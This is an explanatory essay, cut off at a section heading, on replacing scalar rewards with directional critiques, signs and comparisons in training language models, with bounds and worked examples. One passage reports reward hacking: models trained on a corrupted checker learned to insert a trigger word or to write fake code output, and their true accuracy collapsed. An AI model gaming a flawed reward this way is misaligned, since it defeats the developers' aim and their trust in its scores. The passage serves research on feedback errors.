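# Can Directional Critiques Replace Scalar Rewards in Training AI Policies?

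## How feedback becomes a direction of improvement

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by making attempts and receiving feedback on them. This is now a standard stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large body of writing, then sets it tasks, scores its replies, and adjusts it to make high-scoring replies more frequent. The score is usually one number per attempt, called a *scalar reward*. Human teachers mostly give feedback of another kind, such as that a paragraph is too long, or that Tuesday's draft was better than today's. Such feedback is *directional*, meaning that it specifies which way to change the attempt, and sometimes by how much. Whether it could replace the scalar reward depends on how feedback changes the model, and on what happens to that change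 when some of the feedback is wrong.

### Policy, reward and gradient

A *policy* is a rule that turns a situation into an action. In a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a reply, and the rule is a probability distribution over possible replies, determined by the model's parameters θ, often billions of numbers. Suppose someone asks a model that writes short factual answers to explain, in at most thirty words, why leaves turn yellow in autumn. Because the model samples its replies, the same policy may produce a correct answer of twenty-five words on one try and a correct but rambling answer of seventy on the next.

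Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to a reply that is correct and within the limit, and 0 to any other. The *expected reward* J(θ) is the average reward over the prompts and over the policy's sampled replies. Because the rewards are 0 and 1, it equals the pass rate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models the training of language models this way, with one reward for the complete reply and none for the individual words.

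The *policy gradient*, ∇J, collects the slopes of J in every parameter and points in the direction in which J rises fastest. Computing it exactly would take an average over every possible reply, so training methods estimate it from samples, using the identity

∇J(θ) = E[ r · ∇log π(y) ]

where y is a sampled reply, r is its reward, π(y) is the probability that the policy gave it, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. In practice one samples some replies, weights each one's "more of this" direction by its reward, and averages. This is the REINFORCE method, the ancestor of most methods now in use. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel over many samples. As Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, note, it stays unbiased if one subtracts from every reward a baseline that does not depend on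 the action.

In a one-parameter version, the policy writes the short, passing answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the long, failing one otherwise. Then J = p, and the slope of J in z is p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at p = 0.25. The sampled estimate has the same average. A passing answer comes up a quarter of the time and contributes 0.75, while a failing answer comes up three quarters of the time, contributes 0 and leaves the policy unchanged, so the average is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

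### Four kinds of feedback on one attempt

Suppose the model has just written the seventy-word answer. Its *score* is 0. A *sign* is a plus or minus for one dimension of the attempt or one parameter of the model. Here, the sign for length is a minus. A *comparison* judges this attempt against another. A judge who sees the seventy-word answer next to a forty-five-word one picks the shorter. Both answers exceed the limit and score 0, so the comparison distinguishes two attempts that the scalar reward does not. A *critique* is feedback in words, such as "cut the last two sentences; the loss of chlorophyll already explains the color."

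Verbal feedback is directional only if it indicates which way to change the output. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cup of coffee. A customer who says the coffee is too hot wants it cooler, but hasn't specified how cool. A customer who says the temperature is off has identified the attribute, but not whether to heat or chill the coffee. A score of three out of ten doesn't identify the attribute, since the problem could be temperature, acidity, roast, sweetness or cream.

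A barista told only that the temperature is wrong can only guess whether to raise or lower it, and will be right half the time, so on average the guess gains nothing. The remark still saves work, because one trial cup shows which way to change the temperature, while a barista given only a score may need five, one for each attribute. Nie and colleagues accordingly rank non-directional words above a score and below directional words. Their experiments with these kinds of feedback involve editing prompts and other text, which is a separate matter. Even a customer who says "too hot" doesn't specify how much cooler the coffee should be, and most critiques will also leave out the size of the change.

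A critique such as "Cut the last two sentences" gives a direction in the space of answers, which still has to be converted into a direction in the space of parameters, like the gradient ∇J. One way is to train the model to make the shortened answer more likely. Errors in this conversion damage the final direction just as errors in the critique would.

### How little a pass/fail reward contains

The scalar rewards that critiques would replace carry little information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward in current language-model training as often binary, for example whether a program passes its unit tests, and calls it an information bottleneck. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." This gives the model the correction,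 whereas a failed test would have given it only a 0.

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when passing and failing are equally likely. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of ways to fine-tune models with fewer resources, calculates the total for a training run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the total is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same reckoning, when attempts are thousands of words long, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token (a word or piece of a word) than ordinary supervised training.

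On hard tasks, the reward provides even less information. Huang and colleagues point out that when rewards are 0 or 1, the estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct reply. If the short-answer model passes 1% of the time and makes eight attempts at a question, all eight fail in 92% of cases, and the model isn't updated.

Some rewards are less coarse than this. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) use rubrics to train models on medical, legal and financial questions. An AI judge checks each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the verdicts add up to a graded score with a maximum of 1. The score carries more than one bit of information, but it leaves out which criteria the answer failed, and a writer would want that list to improve the answer.

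*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the observation that reinforcement learning works even though the shortage of bits in its rewards ought to cripple training. It can bring strong gains in as few as ten update steps. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well, although it draws a signal from every word. The essay's explanation is that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in word-by-word prediction concern incidental wording. The essay labels itself speculative and makes the large assumption that the reward measures what the developer wants. It also argues more generally that extra compute or data can average out variance but cannot remove bias. If that is right, a critique that is rich in information but slightly off target could be worse in the long run than a reward that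 carries little information but is on target, though an inequality is needed to show how much worse.

### What smoothness guarantees

A direction of improvement is worth following only if J does not turn downward as soon as the policy moves. The usual way to exclude this is *L-smoothness*: over a distance d in parameter space, the gradient changes by at most L·d. It follows that J can fall below its straight-line forecast by no more than a quadratic term,

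J(θ') ≥ J(θ) + ⟨∇J(θ), θ' − θ⟩ − (L/2)‖θ' − θ‖²

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, take the mirror image of this inequality, for a function to be minimized, as their definition of smoothness.

Expected reward is smooth in some standard cases. Papini and colleagues prove this for Gaussian policies (common in robotics) and for softmax policies, which turn a list of numbers into probabilities. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for policies that carry an internal state from step to step. If the first derivative of the log-probabilities is at most G, the second at most M, and the reward at most r_max, then J is smooth. For a task with a single action, the bound on L reduces to r_max(M + G²). In the one-parameter example, G is 1 and M is 1/4,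 so the bound is 1.25. The true value, the maximum rate of change of p(1 − p), is about 0.096. The bound is about thirteen times too large even in this small problem, which suggests how loose such constants can be. A network with billions of parameters is unlikely to have a useful value of L over the whole parameter space, so what follows is better read as an account of how errors accumulate than as a forecast of training times.

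Now let the policy take a step of size η in some direction u of length at most 1, so that θ' = θ + ηu. Smoothness gives

J(θ') ≥ J(θ) + η⟨∇J, u⟩ − Lη²/2

The middle term is the gain, and its size depends on the direction of u. The inner product ⟨∇J, u⟩ equals ‖∇J‖ if u is the steepest unit direction, zero if u is perpendicular to it, and −‖∇J‖ if u is its opposite. The last term bounds the loss from curvature, and the loss can reach that bound whether or not u is a good direction. The inequality holds wherever u comes from, so a sign, a comparison or a critique can supply it as well as a reward can. Papini and colleagues likewise state their own lower bound for an arbitrary parameter update.

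Imperfect feedback enters through one condition on the average direction:

E⟨∇J, u⟩ ≥ ρ‖∇J‖ − b

The *alignment* ρ is the share of the steepest possible improvement that the direction captures on average. The *bias* b is an error in the direction that does not average out or shrink with the true slope.

The rest is bookkeeping. Put the condition into the smoothness inequality and add up T steps. The total gain in J cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the starting policy and the best one, so

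Δ ≥ ηρ · (sum of the T gradient norms) − Tηb − TLη²/2

Dividing by Tηρ and rearranging gives

average ‖∇J‖ ≤ Δ/(Tηρ) + Lη/(2ρ) + b/ρ

Larger steps shrink the first term on the right and swell the second. The two balance at η = √(2Δ/(LT)), which leaves

average ‖∇J‖ ≤ √(2LΔ/T)/ρ + b/ρ

With Δ = L = 1 and T = 200 steps, a perfect direction (ρ = 1, b = 0) gives a bound of 0.1 on the average gradient norm. A direction that is right 60% of the time and exactly reversed otherwise has ρ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which raises the bound to 0.5. Lowering it to 0.1 takes 5,000 steps, 25 times as many.

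A direction that is five times worse needs twenty-five times as many steps because the guaranteed gain per step scales with the square of ρ. With a gradient of norm g, the best step size is ρg/L and the guaranteed gain per step is (ρg)²/(2L). When ρ is a fifth as large, the best step is a fifth as long and each unit of movement gains a fifth as much. At g = 0.1 and L = 1, the perfect direction gains 0.005 per step and needs 200 steps to close a gap of 1, while the 60% direction gains 0.0002 per step and needs 5,000.

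Unreliable feedback magnifies any bias that comes with it. A bias of b = 0.02, divided by ρ = 0.2, puts a floor of 0.1 under the bound, which no number of steps can remove. With perfect alignment (ρ = 1), the same bias would leave a floor of 0.02.

The same inequality applies to scalar reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that ∇log π(y) never exceeds length 1, and that the policy updates after every attempt with u = r·∇log π(y). The estimate is unbiased, so b = 0. The average of ⟨∇J, u⟩ is ‖∇J‖², so ρ equals ‖∇J‖, and the alignment shrinks as the gradient does. Where the slope is 0.1, the alignment is also 0.1, half that of the 60% direction, and the same arithmetic gives 20,000 attempts. This comparison favors the directional side, because it assumes that the feedback identifies the steepest direction in parameter space 60% of the time, which no sentence about an answer does,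 and because real training averages many attempts before each step. Critiques might still have a larger ρ, while reward has the advantage that b is zero, provided that the checker scores answers correctly.

### Random and systematic error

Whether an error ends up in ρ or in b depends on its structure. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in checkers that give rewards of 0 and 1. An error is *random* if, given whether the answer is correct, it is independent of the question and of what the model wrote. The standard model is a coin flip on each verdict. An error is *systematic* if it does depend on the question and the answer, for instance if the checker passes anything that contains a certain word. Critiques can have both kinds of error. A critic might misread one answer in ten at random, which is noise, or always ask for a little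 more detail, which is bias.

The critic that favors detail shows how this floor arises. When the model's answers are seventy words long, the true gradient toward brevity is steep and outweighs the critic's bias. At thirty-three words, the gradient is weak enough for the critic's constant bias to cancel it, so the answers stop getting shorter just over the limit. More critiques from the same critic will not help because they share that bias.

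Ajalloeian and Stich prove the general version. In their bounds, reducing the step size shrinks the noise term but not the bias term. They construct a case in which the gradient settles exactly at the floor, so the floor is not an artifact of a weak proof. They also prove that training still reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, though more slowly, when the systematic error is proportional to the true gradient and smaller than it. In the notation above, such an error lowers ρ and leaves b at zero. An error is harmful when it persists as the true slope nears zero, and it can make training diverge as well as stall. In their example, the true slope never exceeds 1 in size, a constant error of size 2 acts in the opposite direction, and the procedure diverges at any step size.

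For random errors, theory and experiment agree fairly well. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training under GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the mean of its group. In its model, the outcome of training depends on Youden's index, the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. If a checker flips 40% of its verdicts at random, the index is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same as ρ for the 60% direction. When the index is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero training makes it worse. In experiments on Python programming tasks, training switched from improving the policy to worsening it at the predicted point.

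Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, reduce critiques of an agent's individual steps to +1, 0 or −1. They prove that, to first order, the extra improvement from critiques is proportional to the same factor, 2 × accuracy − 1, with accuracy weighted by each step's influence on the update. They also flipped critiques at random in a task where the agent has to discover a user's preferences by asking questions. The final score was 80.3 with intact critiques, 22.3 with 40% flipped, and 18.3 with no critiques. Individual scores deserve little weight because the decline was far from smooth. The agent scored 40.0 with 10% flipped but 65.0 with 20% flipped, and it still reached 30.3 with half flipped, when the critiques contain no information.

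A factor of twenty-five looks too pessimistic for some real runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a model that reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. This is probably because each update averages over many attempts, which cancels much of the noise. The survey also reports a model that collapsed at 30% flips, although the theory predicts only slower learning. Under a fixed training budget, slower learning also means a less accurate result, since a run that stops at 200 steps stops at a bound of 0.5.

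Averaging several opinions reduces random error. If twenty-five independent critics, each right 60% of the time, vote on the direction, the majority is right about 85% of the time and ρ rises from 0.2 to about 0.69. This gain depends on the critics making independent errors. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes, because they tend to err on the same cases. Averaging does not remove these shared errors, so they become systematic errors in the feedback the policy learns from.

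Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors by training models to add decimal numbers with a deliberately corrupted checker. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, kept reasoning mostly correctly, and leveled off below the result with an uncorrupted checker. When the checker passed any answer containing "python" instead, the model began writing code-like text with invented output, and its true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, according to figures Gupta and Joshi quote. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

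Systematic errors in feedback do not always do lasting harm. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark, the model dropped the mark and caught up with a model trained without checker errors. This error was as systematic as the others, but it only slowed training, because the model could avoid it and still answer correctly. The harm depends on whether an error pushes the model away from correct answers, which the error rate does not measure.

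### A small gradient is not the best policy

The bound limits the size of the gradient, which can be small either because the model almost always passes or because it almost always fails. In the one-parameter example, the slope is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 whether the model passes 99.9% of the time or 0.1% of the time. A guarantee that the average gradient norm is below 0.1 therefore holds in both cases.

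Huang and colleagues show how REINFORCE can walk into the bad end from a good start. They construct a problem in which the starting model finds a best answer about once in six tries or better. Expected reward then rises at every step, and meanwhile the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small. Roughly speaking, common and fairly good answers gain probability faster than the rare excellent one and crowd it out. The gradient all but vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. Nothing random is involved, since the result holds for exact gradients. They relate the two quantities by an inequality of the form

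J* − J(θ) ≤ c · (largest ratio of π*(y) to π(y)) · ‖∇J(θ)‖

where J* is the best achievable reward, π* is a best policy and c is a constant. A small gradient implies a nearly best policy only while that ratio stays moderate, that is, while the policy still gives reasonable probability to the answers that a best policy would give.

With directional feedback, the step size need not shrink with the slope. In the one-parameter example at a pass rate of 0.1%, ordinary gradient ascent takes steps proportional to a slope of 0.001, and with a step-size factor of 0.1 it needs about 10,000 steps to bring the pass rate to one half. A correct sign is positive however shallow the slope, so steps of fixed length 0.1 reach the same pass rate in 70. The sign of the slope might not be enough in the construction of Huang and colleagues, where the steepest route leads away from the best answer. A critique that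 describes the missing answer could point in a different direction. A reward cannot direct the policy toward an answer it never samples. In the analysis of Rad and colleagues, an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero throughout training.

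## Learning from the sign of each gradient coordinate

The 70-step climb in the one-parameter example used only the sign of the slope. The method called signSGD does the same for every parameter of a model at once. Its name comes from SGD, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which moves each parameter in proportion to its estimated slope. At each step, signSGD estimates the slopes from a batch of samples, keeps only the sign of each estimate, and moves every parameter by the same amount η:

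θ_i ← θ_i + η · sign(ĝ_i)

Here ĝ_i is the estimate of g_i, the true slope of J in parameter i. If the estimates for three parameters are 0.2, −0.01 and 5, a step with η = 0.1 changes the parameters by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. SGD with the same η would change them by +0.02, −0.001 and +0.5.

If a policy has one parameter for each feature of an answer, such as length, technical detail and formality, a critic who says only "more" or "less" about each feature supplies these signs. The parameters of a language model do not correspond to features in this way, and nobody can name a sign for each of a billion parameters. The theorems therefore cover a favorable case, in which turning the critic's words into parameter changes adds no error.

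### What a wrong sign costs

Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) prove in *signSGD* that the method converges under three assumptions. First, J has an upper bound, as a pass rate does at 1. Second, J is smooth in each coordinate, with a separate constant L_i for each parameter, so when the parameters move from θ to θ', J can fall below the linear prediction from the gradient at θ by at most ½ Σ L_i(θ'_i − θ_i)². Third, each estimate ĝ_i is correct on average and has a variance of at most σ_i².

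Every parameter moves by η, so curvature costs at most η²‖L‖₁/2, where ‖L‖₁ is the sum of the L_i. A parameter with the right sign adds η|g_i| to the forecast, and one with the wrong sign subtracts the same amount. The expected gain from a step is therefore at least

η‖g‖₁ − 2η Σ |g_i| · P(sign i is wrong) − η²‖L‖₁/2

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, is the sum of the absolute slopes.

The middle term looks dangerous, since noise can make a great many signs wrong. But a sign can be wrong only if the estimate misses the true slope by at least |g_i|. By Markov's inequality, the probability of such a miss is at most the average absolute error divided by |g_i|. By Jensen's inequality, the average absolute error is at most the root-mean-square error, which is at most σ_i. Multiplying through by |g_i| gives

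|g_i| · P(sign i is wrong) ≤ σ_i

Signs are unreliable where the slope is small compared with the noise, but a wrong sign does little harm there. With σ_i = 0.1, the sign of a slope of 1 is wrong at most 10% of the time. For a slope of 0.05, the inequality gives no useful limit on the error rate, but even a sign that is always wrong loses only 0.05η.

In the notation of the inequality for imperfect directions, with the ℓ1 norm as the measure, signSGD has an alignment of 1 and a bias of up to 2‖σ‖₁. Averaging n samples before taking the sign divides that bias by √n, so Bernstein and colleagues let the batch grow with the length of the run. For T steps they use T samples per step and η = 1/√(‖L‖₁T), and obtain

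average ‖g‖₁ ≤ [√‖L‖₁ (Δ + ½) + 2‖σ‖₁] / √T

The whole run uses N = T² samples. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many steps and 16 times as many samples. The standard guarantee for SGD scales the same way. This is a problem for critiques because the method averages numerical slopes before taking the sign, and a critic who can say only "more" or "less" provides no numbers to average.

Measuring progress in the ℓ1 norm also makes the method look somewhat better than the ordinary Euclidean norm does. In Euclidean terms, a sign step with no errors has alignment ρ = ‖g‖₁/(√d‖g‖), where d is the number of parameters. This is 1 if all slopes are equally large, but about 0.001 if nearly all the slope belongs to one parameter out of a million, because most of the step's length then goes to parameters that hardly matter. Bernstein and colleagues call the square of this ratio the density of the gradient.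 They measured it throughout the training of a small image classifier and found that both the gradient and its noise were dense, in which case using only the signs loses little.

### Symmetric noise and majority votes

Large batches are unnecessary if the errors in each slope are symmetric around zero and their distribution has a single peak, as a bell curve does. An inequality that Gauss published in 1823 then limits the probability of a wrong sign to 2/(9S²) when the signal-to-noise ratio S = |g_i|/σ_i is above 2/√3, about 1.15, and to ½ − S/(2√3) when it is below. Both limits are under ½ for any nonzero slope, so even the sign of a very small slope is right more often than wrong. At S = 2 the limit is 5.6%, compared with 50% from Markov's inequality. At S = 0.1 it is 47%, while Markov's inequality gives no useful limit.

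Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, use this to prove convergence with a single sample per step. Their bound on the gradient shrinks as 1/√N, but it counts slopes that stand out from the noise as |g_i| and fainter ones as g_i²/σ_i. The square appears because the sign of a faint slope is correct more than half the time by a margin that is also proportional to the slope. When another image classifier was trained, every slope was faint by about the fortieth pass through the data. The noise was close to symmetric with one peak for the parameters that the researchers inspected.

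Chen and Wang (2026), in *Enhancing SignSGD*, prove a bound for any fixed batch size n under the same assumption about the noise. The gradient's average ℓ1 norm is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a floor of ‖σ‖₁/√n, so halving the floor takes four times the batch size. They interpret the floor as a level below which no number of steps can bring the gradient. That seems too pessimistic, because the same theorem also bounds a noise-weighted measure, Σ min(|g_i|, g_i²/s_i), where s_i is the noise left after averaging the batch, and this bound has no floor. With one parameter and s = 1, a value of 0.01 for the weighted measure implies a slope of at most 0.1, while the ℓ1 bound never guarantees a slope below 1. Under symmetric noise, then, the floor comes from how the proof converts the weighted measure into the ℓ1 norm, and training can go below it, though slowly.

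Several critics can replace a batch. In a *majority vote*, each of M critics gives a sign for each parameter, and the parameter moves in the direction most of them choose. Engineers first wanted this for training on many machines, because sending a sign takes only one bit per parameter. When the noise is symmetric and single-peaked, Bernstein and colleagues prove that voting replaces ‖σ‖₁ in the bound with ‖σ‖₁/√M, the same reduction as averaging the gradient values. A hundred critics who give only signs can therefore reduce the noise term tenfold.

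The vote also tolerates some bad critics. If a fraction α of the voters invert or randomize their signs, the noise term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), provided α is below one half. When 40% of the voters do this, the factor is 5, and it takes 25 times as many voters to compensate. The proof assumes that the bad voters choose their distortion before they see their own gradient estimate, so it does not cover AI judges that all fail on the same answers.

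Without symmetry, a majority vote can be wrong more often than a single critic. For example, if each critic's estimate of a slope is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, the true slope is positive, at 4.1. But a single critic reports a minus 90% of the time, and a majority of three does so 97% of the time. If 25 critics gave numbers instead, their average would have the correct sign about 93% of the time, because one estimate of 50 outweighs 24 estimates of −1.

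### Signs that are right more than half the time

All these arguments require the noisy sign to be right more often than wrong. *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (Safaryan and Richtárik, 2019) assumes this directly. For every parameter with a nonzero slope, the sign must be correct with some probability p_i above ½. The variance need not be bounded, and the underlying estimate may be biased. A critic who exaggerates every fault tenfold satisfies the condition. The critic from the previous section who always asks for a little more detail violates it near the word limit, where that request is usually wrong.

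A parameter now contributes η|g_i| with probability p_i and −η|g_i| otherwise, for an average of η(2p_i − 1)|g_i|. Adding up T steps with a fixed η gives

average Σ (2p_i − 1)|g_i| ≤ Δ/(ηT) + η‖L‖₁/2

The guarantee weakens as p_i nears one half because the slope's weight on the left-hand side shrinks. Suppose the right-hand side has fallen to 0.01. A coordinate whose sign is right 90% of the time can then have a slope of at most 0.0125, while one whose sign is right 51% of the time can have a slope as large as 0.5. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a sign that is right 51% of the time needs 2,500 times as many steps as a perfect one. At one half the weight is zero, so the theorem allows any slope.

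Safaryan and Richtárik tracked these probabilities on a ten-variable version of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley. With the smallest batches, some of the probabilities were well below one half and the method diverged. It oscillated when they were near one half, and it made steady progress as larger batches raised them toward 1.

For a fixed p_i, the probability that a majority vote gets the sign wrong falls exponentially in M, which is faster than 1/√M. (A fourth voter adds nothing to three, because ties cancel the benefit.) But the exponent contains (2p_i − 1)², so when p_i is 51%, it takes thousands of voters to reduce the error much. With symmetric noise, every p_i approaches one half as the slope along its coordinate approaches zero.

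The 70-step climb is fast only if someone can look at a failed answer and tell which direction the policy should move. Suppose instead that the sign comes from the REINFORCE estimate on one attempt at a time, and that the policy starts at a pass rate of 0.1%. Failed attempts leave the policy unchanged, so the sign is never wrong, but at first it is missing on 999 of every 1,000 attempts. This still satisfies a relaxed version of the condition, which requires only that the sign agree with the slope more often than it disagrees. The climb to a pass rate of one half then takes 70 successful attempts and about 10,600 attempts in all, so taking the sign of a reward-based estimate does not reduce the number of attempts needed.

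### Noise with extreme values

In language-model training, slope estimates occasionally take enormous values. Theorists describe such *heavy-tailed* noise by assuming only that the average of |ĝ_i − g_i|^κ is finite, for some κ above 1 and at most 2. When κ = 2, this is the usual bounded-variance assumption. When κ is below 2, the variance can be infinite, and SGD can diverge because a single extreme estimate can move the parameters arbitrarily far. signSGD moves a parameter by η however large the estimate is.

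Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that the gradient's average ℓ1 norm over T steps shrinks as T^(−(κ−1)/(3κ−2)) under signSGD with momentum (a running average of recent gradients). Halving that norm takes 16 times as many steps at κ = 2, 32 times at κ = 1.5 and 256 times at κ = 1.2. Extreme values therefore still slow training, but they no longer prevent it from converging.

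Clipping, the usual remedy, caps the length of the gradient and converges at a comparable rate, but the best cap depends on the noise and changes during the run. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Kornilov, Zmushko et al., 2025) shows that sign-based updates need no cap. Its guarantee holds with high probability for a single run, whereas most earlier guarantees were for the average over many runs. If the noise is also symmetric with one peak, majority voting restores the 16-fold scaling for every κ above 1.

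Using only the sign of each gradient coordinate can work better than also using its magnitude, even when the noise has finite variance, if that noise is concentrated in a few parameters. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Tao, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compares signSGD's guarantee with the best possible guarantee for SGD on the same class of problems. When the noise is confined to one of d parameters, signSGD can need as few as 1/d as many samples. When the noise is equally strong in every parameter, the advantage in the noise term disappears. The paper uses a class of problems and a measure of progress that suit sign-based methods. Under the standard Euclidean assumptions, no such advantage could appear, because SGD is the best possible method in the worst case.

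The experiments fit the explanation. In an image classifier, the noise was fairly even across parameters, and SGD reached a lower training loss than signSGD. In two small language models, the noise was much more uneven, and signSGD reached the lower loss. This is good evidence that training can work without the size of each slope. It is weaker evidence that training can work with signs from critics, because every sign in these runs came from a numerical gradient the computer had already calculated.

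### Two problems on which signs fail

Insensitivity to large values helps with outliers, but it does harm when those values determine the sign of the average gradient. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) construct an example in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, with one parameter x between −1 and 1. Restated for maximization, the objective is J = x/4, and the estimated slope is 4 with probability ¼ and −1 with probability ¾. The average is ¼, so the estimates are unbiased, and SGD raises J by η/16 per step on average. But the estimate has the correct sign only with probability p = ¼, so signSGD moves x by −η/2 and lowers J by η/8 per step on average. A smaller step only slows the decline.

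To interpret the numbers, suppose one reader in four badly needs a longer answer, while the other three slightly prefer a shorter one. If J is the average benefit to readers, the answer should be longer, but a critic drawn at random from this group usually says "shorter", and a vote among all of them almost always favors "shorter". Safaryan and Richtárik make the general point for voters with different objectives. Multiplying one voter's objective by a thousand may completely change the best compromise, but every sign stays the same, so no method that receives only signs can find the new compromise.

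The other failure needs two parameters and no skewed noise. Let

J(x) = −½[(1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂)² + (−0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂)²]

which has its maximum of 0 at the origin, and start at (1, 1), where J = −1. Each step samples one of the two squares at random. At the starting point, the sampled gradient is (−3, 1) for one square and (1, −3) for the other. Their average is (−1, −1), so both parameters should decrease. But each sample, reduced to signs, lowers one parameter and raises the other by the same amount. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore stays at 2 forever, whatever the step sizes, and J never exceeds −1. Each sign is right exactly half the time at the start, so the success-probability condition fails by the smallest possible margin.

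Averaging the two samples before taking signs would solve this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues also give a version with sharp corners, in which signSGD stays on the same line even with the exact gradient, so a larger batch doesn't help. Since expected reward is smooth for standard kinds of policy, the smooth version is the greater concern for training on critiques. It corresponds to critiques that arrive one at a time, each combining a strong demand about one feature with a mild, mistaken one about another.

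### Error feedback needs the magnitudes

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a fix called *error feedback*, which stores what the sign step left out. At each step, the method adds the stored remainder e to the intended update ηĝ, takes the signs of the total, and scales them by the average absolute value of the total's entries. It moves the parameters by the result and stores the total minus this result as the new e.

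In the two-parameter problem with η = 0.1, suppose the sample at (1, 1) is (−3, 1). The intended update is (−0.3, 0.1). Its entries have an average size of 0.2, so the parameters move by (−0.2, 0.2). This leaves a remainder of (−0.1, −0.1), which points toward the origin. If the two squares alternate, the remainder grows to (−0.24, −0.24) after the second step. On the third step it outweighs the positive entry of the scaled sample, so both signs are negative and both parameters finally decrease. For smooth problems, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this method converges at the same rate as SGD, apart from an extra term that shrinks faster than the rest.

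All of this arithmetic starts from −3 and 1, and one could not calculate the 0.2 or the remainder from their signs alone. If a critic says "less of this, more of that" without saying how much, there is no remainder to store, so error feedback cannot help. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) observes that error feedback is roughly the ordinary gradient method. When J is maximized, the parameters plus the stored remainder follow plain gradient steps.

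Other repairs also use numerical slopes. Chen and Wang add random noise to each slope before taking the sign, so a small slope gives a nearly even mix of pluses and minuses and a large one gives a consistent sign. The average of many signs then reflects the size of the slope. On a 100-class image benchmark, this raised accuracy from about 65% to 76%, just below SGD's 77%. *StoSignSGD* (2026) also randomizes the sign, but uses the gradients to set the amount of randomness. A critic could supply some of the missing information by grading the remarks, for instance with "much longer" and "slightly shorter". Even that coarse distinction might be enough in the example of the four readers.

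### Fixed steps near the optimum

Even with perfect signs, fixed-size steps can keep overshooting close to the goal. Suppose the best length for an answer is 30 words and each remark changes the length by ten. A 35-word answer is told "shorter" and becomes 25 words, then is told "longer" and returns to 35. Li and colleagues give a mathematical example. On J = −(x₁² + x₂²), signSGD with step η starting at (η/2, η/2) alternates forever between that point and (−η/2, −η/2). Gradient ascent does not do this, because its steps shrink along with the slope.

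The term η‖L‖₁/2 in Safaryan and Richtárik's bound reflects this behavior, since with a fixed step the method reaches only a neighborhood of a point where the gradient vanishes. A smaller step makes the neighborhood smaller but takes more steps to reach it. Fixed steps also confine each parameter to a grid of spacing η. Tao and colleagues use this grid to prove a limit on signSGD, constructing a function that has the same slope at every grid point the method visits, so the gradient gives no indication of progress. Momentum does not help in the worst case. *When and Why Muon Wins* (Tao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching limit for signSGD with momentum, using a gradient that rotates so that its components cancel in the running average.

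Li and colleagues restore fast convergence by scaling each step with the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which again requires magnitudes. Without magnitudes, training can use steps that shrink on a schedule, but steps that shrink too fast can leave a parameter short of its best value. If the first step is 0.1 and each later step is half the previous one, a parameter can never travel farther than 0.2. If step k has length 0.1/√k, the total distance grows without limit. A parameter that starts 5 units from its best value then arrives after about 660 steps, when the step length has shrunk to 0.004. With such steps, Safaryan and Richtárik prove that the smallest weighted gradient so far goes to zero at a rate of log T/√T, provided the signs are right more than half the time.

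They also analyze a variant that removes the logarithm. After each sign step, it compares J at the old and new points and keeps the better one. This requires only a reliable judgment of which point is better, not a slope or a score.

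## Learning from exact comparisons of two candidates

A judge who can tell which of two policies is better can check whether a step has raised J and can also supply the direction of the step. Optimization theorists call such a judge a *comparison oracle*. Given two parameter settings, it returns the one with the higher J, or either one if they tie. An exact oracle is never wrong, however close the two candidates are. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an adjustable exoskeleton for people with impaired legs. A wearer may be unreliable at rating comfort as a number, but can usually tell which of two settings is more comfortable.

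### The sign of a slope from one comparison

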